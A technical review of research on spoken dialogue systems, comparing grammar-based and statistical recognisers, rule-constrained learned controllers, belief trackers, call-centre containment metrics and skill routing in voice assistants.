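The same arithmetic gives rough estimates for other users, assuming the error rates inside and outside the grammar's coverage stayed the same. If speakers kept to the grammar 90% of the time, the grammar-based version would misunderstand about 25% of utterances and the statistical one about 34%. If they kept to it only 10% of the time, the figures would be 81% and 83%. Whether people know what they can say therefore affects the rate of misunderstanding much more than the choice of recogniser does.

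On questions outside the grammar's coverage, the statistical recogniser got about ten percentage points more words right than the grammar-based one, but no more of the questions were interpreted correctly. A likely reason is that the team had developed its interpretation rules on the same 575 sentences, so a more accurate transcript of an unforeseen question often matched no rule. The task also gave no credit for partial success, because a partly translated medical question is seldom useful.

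The grammar-based version's advantage was fairly robust. In French, it gave the clearly better result for 83 utterances and the statistical version for 46, and the Japanese results were similar. The grammar-based version made fewer errors for eight of the twelve speakers, more for three, and the same number for one. But twelve speakers is a small sample, and one of them supplied a fifth of the utterances.

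Hockey and Rayner (2005), in *Comparison of Grammar-Based and Statistical Language Models Trained on the Same Data*, found a similar advantage with Clarissa, a voice system that guided astronauts through procedures on the International Space Station. The grammar-based version misunderstood 6.0% of 8,158 utterances, and the best statistical version misunderstood 9.6%. The system's developers recorded these utterances. Hockey and Rayner had also recorded newcomers, but excluded that data because astronauts did far better than nearly all of them. This was reasonable for a system meant for astronauts, but it limits the result to people who know the system's coverage well.

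### Teaching users what the grammar covers

If coverage matters more than the recogniser, teaching users what the system covers may help. MedSLT did this by running both recognisers at once, using the grammar-based one for the interpretation and the statistical one to supply material for a help window.

*Practicing Controlled Language through a Help System* (Starlander, Bouillon and colleagues, 2005) describes a help module that compares the statistical recogniser's output with a list of sentences that the grammar covers. Each sequence of $n$ words that a listed sentence shares with the output adds $n^2$ to that sentence's score, so a shared pair of words counts four times as much as a single shared word. The module ignores words like "the" and treats some related words, such as "deep" and "gradual", as interchangeable. It then displays up to ten of the best matches, and the user can pick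 one or rephrase the question.

In the twelve-speaker experiment, half the speakers had this help. The table shows how often each version misunderstood them in the first and last quarters of their sessions:

| | First quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, no help | 58.6% | 52.1% |
| Statistical, no help | 65.8% | 58.1% |
| Grammar, with help | 63.1% | 45.9% |
| Statistical, with help | 64.1% | 56.0% |

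People improved without help too, but the combination of grammar and help improved by 17 points, more than twice as much as any other.

Starlander and colleagues looked more closely at the six people who had used the grammar-based version. The three who had access to help used it often in the first half of their sessions and hardly at all in the second, which suggests they had learned the accepted phrases. One of the three still got worse. This person tried the same sentence ten times, and the statistical recogniser's output was too poor to produce useful suggestions.

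Help also changed what people asked. One speaker wanted to ask "what do you usually take for your headache" but ended up selecting "is your headache usually caused by bright light". This kept the examination moving, but the doctor had not asked the intended question. Success rates based on recognised sentences don't account for such changes.

In *Targeted Help for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Hockey, Lemon and colleagues (2003) ran a controlled test with a simulated robotic helicopter and twenty people who had never used a spoken dialogue system. When the grammar-based recogniser failed, one group saw only "not recognized". The other group heard what the statistical recogniser had picked up, what was wrong with it, and a similar command that would work. For example, the system might say it couldn't interpret "fly between the hospital and the school" and suggest "fly to the hospital". On the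 first task, one of the nine people with help gave up (11%), compared with five of the eleven without it (45%). These numbers are small, but the group with help also finished tasks faster.

### Recordings from two phone services

Hébert (2007), in *Enhancing commercial grammar-based applications using robust approaches to speech understanding*, reached the opposite conclusion about which recogniser was better. Hébert worked for Nuance, which sold speech recognition software, and used recordings from two live phone services, one for an internet provider's customers and one for public transport passengers. The general public used both services, and most callers had little chance to learn the accepted phrases.

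Hébert wanted an upgrade that left the prompts and the code behind them unchanged, so the hand-written grammars stayed. They had previously limited what the recogniser could output. In the upgraded system, a statistical recogniser trained on transcripts of real calls produced the text, and the system used the grammars to find meaningful fragments in it.

To measure the effect of this change in interpretation alone, Hébert applied the old and new methods to human transcripts, which contained no recognition errors. The old method required the whole utterance to match the grammar, while the new one used the same grammar but required only a fragment to match. Excluding recordings of pure noise, the new method reduced the number of out-of-coverage utterances by 31%, from 2,696 to 1,860 out of about 19,500.

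Hébert then tested the complete systems on the audio. Error rates depend on where a service sets its confidence threshold, so Hébert compared the systems across a wide range of thresholds. Over most of that range, the statistical systems made about 30% to 50% fewer errors, except for one version that had problems with its interpretation rules.

Replacing a hand-written grammar with a statistical recogniser didn't always require much data. At the internet provider's main menu, where the grammar covered 350 sentences, training on 250 transcribed utterances worked nearly as well as training on 5,000. At the transport service's question about where a journey would start, the grammar covered more than 20,000 sentences. There, the version that learned individual word sequences did noticeably worse with the smaller training set, though it still beat the grammar.

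In *From rule-based to statistical grammars*, Suendermann, Evanini and colleagues (2009) applied statistical methods at every point in a phone system that routed calls and helped callers fix technical problems. They regularly updated the statistical grammar at each point with speech collected there. On a collection of more than two million utterances, these grammars consistently outperformed even the most carefully designed hand-written ones in a wide range of contexts.

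The team had a commercial interest in this result. In Speech Technology's *SpeechCycle Introduces Vendor Independent Grammar Factory*, team member Roberto Pieraccini promotes a service that keeps updating statistical grammars for client companies. Still, two million utterances from a live system are much stronger evidence about the general public than a few hundred from volunteers.

### Why the experiments disagree

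Hébert attributes the disagreement with Rayner and colleagues to the callers' inexperience. This is plausible, but Hébert's own counts suggest it isn't the whole explanation. About 86% of the callers' utterances were within the old grammars' coverage, compared with 48% in the medical experiment. Phone prompts that ask for one fact at a time leave fewer ways to answer. If coverage were all that mattered, grammars should have had a larger advantage over statistical recognisers in the phone services than in the medical translator.

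A phone service can often use part of an answer. Milward and Knight (2001), in *Improving on Phrase Spotting for Spoken Dialogue Processing*, give the example of a traveller who says "I would like to go to London" when asked for a destination. The question, the word "to" and the already known starting point all indicate that London is the destination. A program can miss one or two of these clues and still fill the slot correctly. Nuance's *Robust parsing grammars* describes giving each slot its own confidence score, so that a service can keep one answer and ask again about another.

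A system that understands only part of a sentence can miss a negation. Milward and Knight point out that a program looking for key phrases may send a traveller to London after hearing "not London". An airline's router could make the same mistake with a passenger who says, "I don't want my money back, I want another flight."

The amount and source of the training data probably mattered too. Hébert had up to 5,000 real utterances for each prompt, whereas MedSLT had 575 sentences in total. *Improving out-of-coverage language modelling in a multimodal dialogue system* (ten Bosch, 2005) describes a bathroom-design system whose statistical model learned only from 200,000 sentences that ten Bosch had generated from the grammar, so it saw no new phrasings. On speech from two groups of newcomers, the grammar got 48.5% and 55.2% of the words right, and the statistical model got 49.9% and 54.1%. Adding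 a "garbage" word to the model, to absorb unexpected speech, raised its scores to 51.5% and 61.3%. The statistical method therefore had no clear advantage until ten Bosch made some allowance for speech the grammar didn't cover.

With enough data, it may be better to combine rules and statistics than to choose between them. Rayner and Hockey (2003), in *Transparent combination of rule-based and data-driven approaches in a speech understanding architecture*, did this in the interpreter of another system for guiding users through procedures. Its clues included both word sequences and matches with hand-written patterns. For each clue $f$ and possible element of meaning $a$, the program estimated

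$$P(a \mid f) = \frac{N_f^a + 1}{N_f + 2}$$

where $N_f$ is the number of training utterances with that clue and $N_f^a$ the number that also had that meaning. If a pattern for "next step" matched ten utterances and nine of them really asked for the next step, its estimate would be 10/12, or 83%. The program went down the list from the highest estimate and accepted each element that was probable enough and compatible with those it had already accepted. Because the best single clue was enough, overlapping clues did not inflate one another's support as they did in MYCIN.

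With a tenth of the training data, the hand-written patterns alone misinterpreted 28.7% of the test utterances and the word sequences alone 70.9%. With all the data, roughly a thousand utterances, the error rates were 27.3% and 25.6%, and combining the two methods lowered the rate to 22.2%. Rules were most valuable at the start of a project, when few users had been recorded, but adding them to the word sequences still reduced errors later.

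### Mismatches between the recogniser and the rules

A statistical recogniser can produce a nearly perfect transcript that the system's rules cannot use. Rayner and colleagues measured this in their 2004 MedSLT study with 524 utterances. In the version of MedSLT they tested, the doctor saw the recognised text and could cancel it before translation. Judges therefore marked each recognised sentence as acceptable or not, and rated the translations of the acceptable ones.

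| | Statistical | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable recognition | 207 | 283 |
| Acceptable recognition but no translation | 94 | 2 |
| Translated | 223 | 239 |

The statistical recogniser produced more acceptable sentences, but the grammar-based version translated more of them. On average, judges rated 22 of the statistical version's translations as bad and 10 of the grammar-based version's.

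Recognition errors that looked trivial could prevent translation. When one speaker asked "is the frequency of the headaches increasing", the statistical recogniser changed "is" to "does". A person would still understand the sentence, but the program could not translate it. Changing "is the pain in the front of the head" to "is a pain in front of head", however, did no harm. Users could not tell which small errors mattered. The grammar-based recogniser largely avoided this problem because it used the same grammar for recognition and interpretation, so nearly everything it recognised also had a translation.

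Rayner and colleagues went through the 94 failures by hand. They classed 30 as simple bugs or missing rules and 29 as cases that a rule of thumb could mostly have handled, but found no obvious fix for the other 35. After more development, about half of the 94 worked. Translation still failed more than ten times as often with the statistical version as with the grammar-based one.

In Rayner and colleagues' 2005 experiment, it helped more to replace the recognised text on the screen with a translation of the system's interpretation back into English, so users could check how the system had understood them. The statistical version then seemed just as predictable as the grammar-based one, although it still made more errors on sentences the grammar covered.

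Hébert found the same kind of mismatch in the internet provider's phone service. One statistical version did poorly there, and many of its errors involved recognised text that differed only slightly from a rule. For instance, the recogniser produced "cancellations" while the rules contained only "cancellation". Hébert wrote a small tool that added words from the training data to the rules if they shared a stem with a word already there. The same revision gave the recogniser the frequency of each phrase, and the two changes together improved accuracy greatly. They made almost no difference to the accuracy of the old grammar-based system, presumably because it could not output a word that its rules lacked.

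Another remedy is to build one model for both recognising and understanding speech. The model in *A Semantically Structured Language Model* (Acero, Wang and Wang, 2004) combined a grammar's structure with word statistics and made roughly half as many understanding errors as a hand-written grammar. It made fewer errors when it guided the recogniser directly than when it interpreted a separate recogniser's output.

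### Unexpected wording and missing functions

Hockey and colleagues give examples of both kinds of coverage gap in the helicopter system. "Fly over to the hospital" failed because of the unexpected word "over", although the helicopter could fly to the hospital. "Zoom in on the red car" failed because the system had no function for zooming in on a particular object.

The comparisons of error rates don't separate these cases, which makes them hard to apply to LLMs. An LLM copes well with paraphrase, so it should understand many of the out-of-coverage utterances that both versions of MedSLT failed on. We can therefore learn little from the error rates of 88% and 89% about how an LLM would do on the same questions. We also can't tell from them how many of those questions asked for something that the system could not have provided anyway.

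The findings about learning may not apply to LLMs either. When a grammar-based system refused a request, users could at least tell that they had gone outside its coverage, and the help window showed them how to get back within it. An LLM can answer a request fluently even when it has no rule for it, so its users may have less opportunity to learn which requests the rules cover.

A closer modern counterpart to the mismatch over "cancellation" is a hand-written filter that checks an LLM's replies for particular words. The LLM can express the same content in different words, which the filter can miss, so paraphrase tests are a useful check on such filters.

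## Experiments in which rules limit a learned controller

A learned control policy picks the action estimated to work best over the rest of the conversation. Ordinary training doesn't stop it from picking one the company forbids, such as transferring money before the caller has given a password. A hand-written flow chart can prevent this, but it covers far fewer situations than a learned policy. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, estimates that a large commercial design might fill 100 pages of flow charts and cover perhaps 1,000 situations, and doubts that any designer could keep ten times as many in mind.

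Several teams used hand-written rules to determine which actions were acceptable and trained a controller to choose among them. They did this because a controller trained only with penalties for forbidden actions would still skip a password check whenever the expected gain exceeded the penalty.

### Nominating actions and choosing one

Williams, in *Integrating expert knowledge into POMDP optimization for spoken dialog systems*, describes a system that AT&T built this way in the late 2000s. At each turn:

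1. A hand-written dialogue manager consults its record of the call and nominates one or more allowed actions.
2. The system condenses the manager's record and the belief state into a short summary, $\hat{x}$.
3. A learned value function $\hat{Q}$ estimates how much reward each nominated action will bring over the rest of the call.
4. The system takes the nominated action with the highest estimate, listens to the reply and updates its records.

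If the manager nominates the actions $\hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_M$, the system picks number

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in \{1,\dots,M\}} \hat{Q}(\hat{x}, \hat{a}_m)$$

An action that the manager did not nominate never enters the comparison, so it cannot win however valuable the controller thinks it is.

Williams used this design for an internal phone line that connected callers to any of 50,000 AT&T employees by name. On the first turn, the manager allowed the system only to ask for the name. After that, the system could ask again or confirm the name. It could ask for a city only if the most likely name was ambiguous, and could transfer the call only after trying to confirm.

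The controller lost 1 point for every action, gained 20 for transferring the caller to the right person and lost 20 for a wrong transfer. These numbers determine how cautious it should be. Suppose, for simplicity, that the system has identified the right person with probability $p$, always understands "yes" and "no", and ends the call after a "no". Transferring immediately earns $40p - 21$ points on average, and confirming first earns $19p - 1$, so confirming is better if $p$ is below about 95%. At 99%, an unrestricted controller would transfer immediately, and a rule that requires confirmation lowers the average score by about 0.8 points.

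Williams compared three versions in simulation: the old hand-written manager, a learned controller that could take any action at any time, and a combination of the two. Williams trained the learned versions on between 10 and 10,000 simulated calls, tested each on 1,000 more, and repeated the whole process ten times. With enough training, both learned versions completed more calls than the old manager and performed about equally well. The combination reached that level with far fewer training calls, and its results varied less between runs. If compulsory confirmation hurt performance at all, the effect was evidently too small to matter much.

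The simulated callers behaved the same way in training and testing, which favours a learned controller. In the 2010 review, Williams cites studies in which controllers trained on an overly simple simulated caller did well with that caller but very poorly with more realistic ones. AT&T staff could also call the combined version, but Williams had only begun to collect data on its use.

Limiting the actions can also make the controller's estimates less accurate. In this kind of training, the value of an action $a$ in situation $s$ depends on the immediate reward $R$ and on the best action available in the next situation, $s'$:

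$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The maximum should include only actions that the rules will allow in $s'$. But the learner receives the short summary rather than the manager's full record, and the same summary can occur with different lists of allowed actions. Williams warns that the controller may therefore estimate future rewards incorrectly.

Suppose that confirming a name is worth 19 points if the rules then allow a transfer and 15 if they require another question. If the summary doesn't distinguish these cases and they are equally common, the learner estimates the value of confirming at 17 in both. It will choose confirming over an alternative worth 16, which is the wrong choice half the time, even though the rules permit both actions. A designer can reduce this problem by putting the facts that the rules depend on into the summary. Williams included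 three such facts, including whether the system had already asked for confirmation.

### Learning only the choices left open

An earlier AT&T experiment trained a restricted controller with human callers instead of simulated ones. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2002) describes NJFun, a phone system that suggested things to do in New Jersey. It needed the type of activity, the place and the time of day.

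The designers made the obvious choices themselves and left the system to learn when to ask an open or a narrow question and when to confirm an answer. This gave 42 situations with two options each, or $2^{42}$ (about 4.4 trillion) possible policies.

Restricting NJFun's options made it practical for the system to learn from people. It had to choose at random during training to find out which option was better, so every option had to make sense to callers. In earlier simulations by other researchers, the learner could even say goodbye at the start of a conversation. NJFun also avoided the problem with future rewards that Williams describes, because its list of allowed actions depended only on information available to the learner.

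The team collected 311 training conversations from 54 AT&T employees, then tested the learned policy on 124 conversations with 21 others. The share of completed tasks rose from 52% to 64%, an increase just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.059). A measure that gave partial credit improved significantly, but participants' own ratings did not.

Completion improved only after people had practised. It rose from 46% to 69% on each person's last four tasks but fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, though the fall could be chance. Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy suited experienced users because most of the training conversations came from people who had already done two tasks. An airline whose passengers call once a year would need to train its policy on conversations with first-time callers.

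Singh and colleagues also estimated how five standard hand-written policies would have performed, using the training conversations that happened to follow each one. The learned policy looked better than four of them but had no significant advantage over the fifth, which always asked open questions and confirmed the answers. These estimates are rough, since each came from 5 to 15 conversations, but they suggest that a simple fixed policy might have done nearly as well.

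### Masking forbidden actions

A controller may also be a neural network that assigns a probability to every action. Williams, Asadi and Zweig, in *Hybrid Code Networks*, a 2017 paper, combine such a network with code that returns a mask, a list containing 1 for each action allowed at that moment and 0 for each forbidden one. The system multiplies the network's probabilities $p_i$ by the mask $m_i$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

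$$p'_i = \frac{m_i\, p_i}{\sum_j m_j\, p_j}$$

Suppose the neural network in an airline's dialogue system gives a probability of 0.7 to issuing a refund, 0.2 to asking for the booking reference and 0.1 to transferring the passenger to an agent. The code forbids the refund because the system has not looked up the booking. Multiplying by the mask leaves 0, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.3. Dividing by 0.3 gives 0, 0.67 and 0.33, so the system asks for the reference.

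The mask blocks the refund at this turn but does not correct the network's estimates, so asking for the reference is still exactly twice as likely as a transfer. A high probability for a forbidden action may mean that the network has misinterpreted the conversation, but the final probabilities no longer show it. A developer who wants to investigate such cases has to log the probabilities before masking.

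Conflicting rules can also leave the system with no action to take. If one rule forbids refunds and another forbids everything else, the denominator in the formula is zero. The developer therefore needs at least one action that no rule can forbid, such as a transfer to staff.

Williams and colleagues tested masks on a restaurant-booking task, which took about 250 lines of hand-written code in total. On artificial conversations, the network needed substantially less training with the mask. In a separate simulation of a name dialler, removing the mask slowed training, which agrees with the earlier AT&T result.

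On conversations between people and a working restaurant system, the network was slightly less accurate with the mask. One version gave the correct reply 54.0% of the time without the mask and 53.1% with it, and another fell from 55.6% to 52.7%. Rules alone scored 33.3%. A reply counted as correct only if it exactly matched the original system's reply, so a mask could lower the score by forbidding an unwise action that the original system had taken. The score is therefore a poor measure of how well a mask prevents forbidden actions.

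The team also used records from Microsoft's customer support, where a sophisticated rule-based manager handled forgotten passwords and inaccessible accounts. Here the network had no mask, because any question could reasonably follow any other. The rule-based manager made no mistakes in 64.9% of the test conversations about passwords and 42.1% of those about accounts. After the network had trained on about 30 labelled conversations, the manager made the first mistake in more test conversations than the network did. The network improved further when the team added conversations generated from the manager's rules to its training data, especially for account problems, where the flow chart was large. But the network only predicted the next step in recorded conversations, so the test doesn't show how customers would have responded to it.

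### Rules with learned probabilities

Rules can also guide a controller without strictly forbidding anything. In *Structured Probabilistic Modelling for Dialogue Management*, Lison (2013) wrote if-then rules and estimated the probabilities or values of their conclusions from data. Under one rule, the probability that a user would ask a robot to release an object depended on whether the robot was carrying one.

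In the experiment, 37 people told a small robot to cross a table, pick up an object and bring it back. Each person did this with three controllers, in varying order. The hand-written controller was a flow chart that chose what to do based on its confidence in an instruction. It ignored the instruction if its confidence was below 0.49, asked the person to repeat it between 0.49 and 0.61, asked for confirmation between 0.61 and 0.73, and acted above 0.73. The other two learned from ten conversations in which Lison had chosen the robot's actions. The statistical controller had 433 parameters to estimate, and the one with probabilistic rules had 28.

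| Average per conversation | Hand-written | Statistical | Probabilistic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to repeat | 18.7 | 12.2 | 0 |
| Requests to confirm | 9.2 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Duration (minutes:seconds) | 6:18 | 7:13 | 5:24 |
| Rating for pleasant, natural flow (1 to 5) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

Probabilistic rules did significantly better than both alternatives on 7 of 15 measures, including the first three in the table but not the rating. People often had to repeat themselves to the hand-written controller because it could not accumulate confidence across several unclear instructions. The statistical controller worked well in common situations but got stuck in situations that were rare in its training data or missing from it. Both of these controllers often mistook the noise of the robot's own movements for speech.

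The "purely statistical" controller contained a good deal of expert knowledge. To make it trainable on so little data, Lison specified by hand which actions were relevant in each situation and gave the others a fixed penalty. The study therefore compares different amounts and forms of hand-written structure. Lison cautions that better tuning could improve the two competing controllers, and that projects with plenty of training data may need less expert knowledge.

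### Learned and hand-written trackers on a bus line

Researchers set the participants' tasks in the experiments with NJFun and the robot. The best evidence from real callers concerns a different component, the tracker, which estimates what the caller wants. As part of a research competition in the summer of 2010, AT&T ran a phone line that gave bus times for Pittsburgh. A hand-written policy chose the actions, but it relied on a statistical tracker that maintained a belief state for each question.

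Williams (2016), in *An Empirical Evaluation of a Statistical Dialog System in Public Use*, analysed 742 calls to this line. After each answer, Williams compared the tracker's best guess with the recogniser's top result for that answer alone:

| Question | Answers | Recogniser correct | Tracker correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus route | 1,520 | 50.6% | 52.6% |
| Location | 2,235 | 59.3% | 55.7% |
| Date | 173 | 71.7% | 80.3% |
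| Time | 157 | 51.0% | 40.1% |
| All | 4,085 | 56.3% | 55.0% |

This result surprised Williams because laboratory studies had found that statistical systems coped better with recognition errors. One cause was a hand-written assumption inside the tracker. Williams had estimated each location's popularity from its number of bus stops, to test whether the tracker could work without data on past calls. "Downtown" covered 17 stops and the airport only one, so the tracker initially assigned downtown about 23 times the airport's probability, although the airport was very popular. A programming error in the confidence scores caused much of the problem with times.

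AT&T's system completed more callers' tasks than any other in the competition. Williams concluded that tracking can help if its models are accurate. The system's policy was hand-written, so the calls are not evidence about learned control.

A tracker can also do without training altogether. Wang and Lemon (2013), in *A Simple and Generic Belief Tracking Mechanism*, used five general rules. If the recogniser reports a value with probability $P$, the belief in that value rises from $b$ to

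$$1 - (1-b)(1-P)$$

If the caller seems to deny the value, the belief falls to $b(1-P)$. Two reports of "Boston", each with probability 0.4, produce a belief of 0.64. MYCIN's certainty factors use the same arithmetic. Wang and Lemon acknowledge that their method cannot handle correlated errors, such as mishearing a caller the same way twice.

Wang and Lemon entered their five-rule tracker in a public contest against 26 learned trackers from eight other teams, using calls to several Pittsburgh bus systems. The rules were more accurate than the speech recogniser's top result on all four test sets and comparable to many of the learned trackers. The best learned trackers did better, particularly those trained on calls to similar systems. Wang and Lemon suggest using the rules in a new service while it collects the calls needed to train a better tracker.

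### When the record is wrong

Nomination and masking can guarantee that a controller follows a rule, but the rule applies to what the system has recorded. Suppose a travel company forbids its phone system to print a ticket until it knows the origin city. A caller says "Boston", the recogniser returns "Austin", and the system records Austin as the origin. The system can then follow the rule and still send the caller a ticket from the wrong city.

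Such errors were fairly common. According to Williams's 2010 review, a commercial AT&T system that asked callers for a city and state understood 77.6% of the answers correctly and accepted a wrong result for 4.9%.

A stricter rule could require the caller to confirm the city. On yes-or-no questions, the recogniser's rate of wrongly accepted results was 1.8%. If it turned "no" into "yes" at that rate, independently of its earlier mistake, the system would accept a wrong city for about one caller in 1,100. This estimate assumes that every caller listens to the question and objects to a wrong city. The rule would also add a turn for every caller.

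The exact wording of the rule therefore matters. The rule in AT&T's name dialler required only that the system had attempted confirmation. One of Wang and Lemon's rules counts a value as confirmed if the caller doesn't object to it. If the system says "OK, Austin. And where to?" and the caller answers the question, the tracker marks Austin as certain. If Austin was a recognition error that a distracted caller failed to correct, every later rule will treat it as fact.

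Williams reproduces a conversation in which an error spread this way through Carnegie Mellon's travel system. The system asked for the caller's name and misrecognised the answer as "Athens in Akron". It then asked whether the caller meant Athens in Georgia or in Greece, which was a sensible question for an ambiguous city, but the caller had never mentioned one. The caller said "Neither", which the system recognised correctly, but it had no suitable response and repeated the question. When the caller gave in and said "Georgia", the system began to arrange a flight from Athens.

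A rule is safer if it uses facts from a source that the conversation cannot change. For example, an airline's refund check can take the booking time from the booking record, though the system still has to find the right booking.

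## Records from deployed phone systems and voice assistants

Logs from phone systems and voice assistants rarely show whether users got what they wanted, so operators have to infer it. Some of the shortcuts they used to do this hid failures of their own rules.

### Calls that never reach a person

In their 2002 patent filing, *Apparatus and method for analyzing an automated response system*, Suhm and Peterson put the cost of a call centre's agents at four or more times all its other costs combined. Managers therefore watch the containment rate, the share of calls that end without reaching an agent. According to the consultancy McKinsey, many organisations track only this rate and don't measure whether callers are satisfied.

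A call counts as contained whether the caller hangs up after hearing her account balance or gives up halfway through the menu. Suhm and Peterson criticise the standard reports of their time for counting both kinds of call as "resolved". The reports also counted visits to each menu without linking them to particular calls, so nobody could reconstruct a caller's path from them.

Suhm and Peterson recorded whole calls, including any conversation with an agent. Software detected the keys callers pressed and some of the prompts they heard, then used a model of the menu to work out the rest. People listened to the conversations with agents and noted why each caller had really phoned.

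In one example of 3,636 calls, the menu fully served 2% of callers, while 18.7% hung up without getting any useful information. If all the callers in the second group hung up inside the menu, a standard report would show a containment rate of 20.7%. The share of these "resolved" calls that had achieved nothing would be

$$\frac{18.7}{2.0 + 18.7} \approx 90\%$$

The patent later describes the centre in its examples as hypothetical, so the calculation shows how badly the measure can mislead but doesn't estimate its typical error.

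It would also be wrong to treat every hang-up as a failure. McKinsey describes an energy company whose phone system tells callers when their power should return, after which many have no reason to stay on the line. Suhm and Peterson therefore looked at what each caller had accomplished in the menu and converted it into agent time saved. They credited the menu with 15 seconds for collecting an account number and 40 seconds for giving out information. If a share $f_i$ of calls completed tasks worth $b_i$ seconds, the average saving per call is

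$$B = \sum_i f_i\, b_i$$

In the example, $B$ was 13.4 seconds. $B$ is a much better measure of what the menu does for the company, but it leaves out the time that callers waste.

Containment and satisfaction can rise together. McKinsey reports that a North American financial company redesigned its phone system around customers' needs, which raised containment by 2% to 5% and satisfaction by 10% to 25% for the types of call affected. This is weak evidence, since McKinsey sells such advice and doesn't name the company. Still, a manager who saw only the containment rate could not have told whether the redesign served customers better or just made agents harder to reach.

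### Callers who avoid the menu

According to McKinsey, some callers press zero repeatedly or say "agent" without listening to the options. Websites advise people to curse, mumble, choose the Spanish option, or press nothing and wait. Suhm and Peterson mention callers who pretended to have a rotary phone, which cannot send touch tones. Neither McKinsey nor Suhm and Peterson count these callers, so their accounts are evidence that people used such tricks, but not of how often.

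A caller who immediately presses 0 is using the menu as written if it offers 0 for "anything else". But an English speaker who chooses Spanish to reach a person sooner is gaming the menu, and so is someone who stays silent to be treated as a rotary phone user. Callers who mumble are exploiting the fallback rule that transfers anyone whose speech the system cannot recognize.

Companies wrote these transfer rules for people who could not use the menu, but a log may not show which callers those are. A silent caller may be pretending she can't use the menu, or she may be looking for her account number. If the company repeats the menu to silent callers instead of transferring them, it also blocks people who need an agent.

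Call records are better at showing where a menu fails. In one of Suhm and Peterson's examples, 9.6% of all calls reached a section that offered a second way to enter an account number. Only 14% of those callers entered it correctly, and the other 86% hung up or went to a general agent. In another example, which is explicitly hypothetical, the menu sent 215 of 307 callers, or 70%, to the right group of agents for their real reason for phoning.

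Such a comparison cannot distinguish callers who misread the options from those who press "new bookings" because sales staff answer faster. Suhm and Peterson suggest that when callers ask for an agent or pretend to have a rotary phone, the usual cause is a confusing menu. They recommend fixing the menu, which is sensible because it also helps honest callers. McKinsey similarly blames menus that use the company's internal terms instead of its customers' words. But neither source measured how much gaming would remain once a menu was clear, and some callers would presumably still prefer a person.

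### Training a model to copy the rules

After Alexa interprets a request, it must choose which of its thousands of skills, or services, should handle it, much as a phone menu routes callers to different groups of agents. This is called skill routing. In *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, Kachuee, Nam and colleagues (2022) explain that the first assistants did this with rules about the words or their interpretation. Rules worked poorly when wording varied and became hard to manage as more skills competed for the same requests. The researchers worked for Amazon's Alexa group, although the paper doesn't name the assistant they tested.

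Kachuee and Lee (2022) recount in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems* that the first learned routers copied the rules. Amazon did not have to pay people to label past requests, because the old system had already made a decision on each one. A faithful copy also would not suddenly change what customers were used to.

In the version that Kachuee and colleagues describe, training a copy means minimising

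$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln \Pi_\theta(a_n \mid X_n)$$

Here $X_n$ describes request $n$ and the skills that could handle it, $a_n$ is the skill the old system chose, and $\Pi_\theta$ is the probability the new model gives to that choice. The quantity is smallest when the model always repeats the old choice, whether or not the customer was satisfied with it.

Suppose a rule sends any request that mentions salmon to the shopping skill. A customer who asks what goes well with salmon hears an offer to buy some, and the log records shopping as the right answer. A model trained on that log may learn that halibut resembles salmon and send questions about halibut to shopping too, extending the mistake to requests the rule didn't cover. If the old system apologised because it had no rule for a request, the model learns to apologise too.

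Kachuee and colleagues write that a copy of a rule-based system "may not generalize much beyond the rule-based approach". They cite earlier work by Alexa's researchers, but that work did not test copying, so the claim is based on experience and on reasoning like that above. AT&T's help desk avoided part of the problem because its training data included calls labelled by people, and those labels could correct the expert's rules.

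*Neural Model Robustness for Skill Routing* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2021) identifies a weakness in a two-part router for Alexa skills. One part lists the skills whose developers have registered them for a given kind of request, and a learned model picks from the list. AT&T's name dialler had a similar design, but developers of Alexa skills can change their registrations at any time, so the model may receive lists unlike those in its training data.

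Li and colleagues trained several models on 10.4 million requests. The models were more than 90% accurate on ordinary traffic. On traffic that imitated changes in which skills were registered, they scored 23 to 41 percentage points below the baseline model's accuracy on ordinary traffic. Newly added skills caused the drop. Inserting two random skills into each list of candidates lowered the baseline model's accuracy by 29 points, whereas removing wrong candidates made its task slightly easier. When the models were trained with random wrong skills added to the lists, they lost no accuracy on the changed traffic.

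In any system where a learned component chooses among options that rules permit, a change to the rules can make the learned component unreliable even if the change itself is correct. The two therefore need to be tested together.

### Learning from customers' reactions

To improve on a copy, a router needs information about which decisions were wrong. In *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, Park, Li and colleagues (2020) drew training examples from live traffic by using customers' reactions to infer what they had wanted. For example, customers often rephrase a request the assistant gets wrong, and the second attempt can reveal the right answer to the first. Kachuee and colleagues point out that this covers only customers who try again. Someone who gives up provides no correction, just as a caller who hangs up is not counted as a failure in a containment report.

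Kachuee and colleagues instead trained a router to maximise a satisfaction score, which combined customers' feedback with the output of models that predict satisfaction. The difficulty is that a log shows the results only of choices that the old system made. If it took action $a$ with probability $\Pi_0$ and the customer's satisfaction was $r$, the training method credits the new model with

$$r\,\frac{\Pi_\theta(a \mid X)}{\Pi_0(a \mid X)}$$

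Suppose the old system sent 10% of a certain kind of request to the photo skill. To estimate what would happen if every such request went there, each logged case that did go there counts ten times. But if a strict rule never sent these requests to the photo skill, there are no cases to count, so the old rules also limit what can be learned about alternatives. The new system must therefore sometimes try those alternatives, which will give some customers worse answers. Errors in these estimates can also change the assistant's behaviour abruptly.

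To limit such changes, Kachuee and colleagues combined two models. A copying model repeats the current system's choices, and a learning model seeks higher satisfaction. For each type of request, the designers measure how often the learning model already agrees with the current system, $\kappa$, and set a minimum rate of agreement, $\tilde\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is below the minimum, the system sends a random share of requests to the copying model:

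$$\rho = \frac{\tilde\kappa - \kappa}{1 - \kappa}$$

If the learning model agrees 80% of the time and the target is 90%, then

$$\rho = \frac{0.9 - 0.8}{1 - 0.8} = 0.5$$

Half the requests go to the copying model, which always agrees with the current system if it is a perfect copy. The other half go to the learning model, which agrees 80% of the time, so overall agreement is 90%. If the target were 99% agreement, the copying model would handle 95% of requests.

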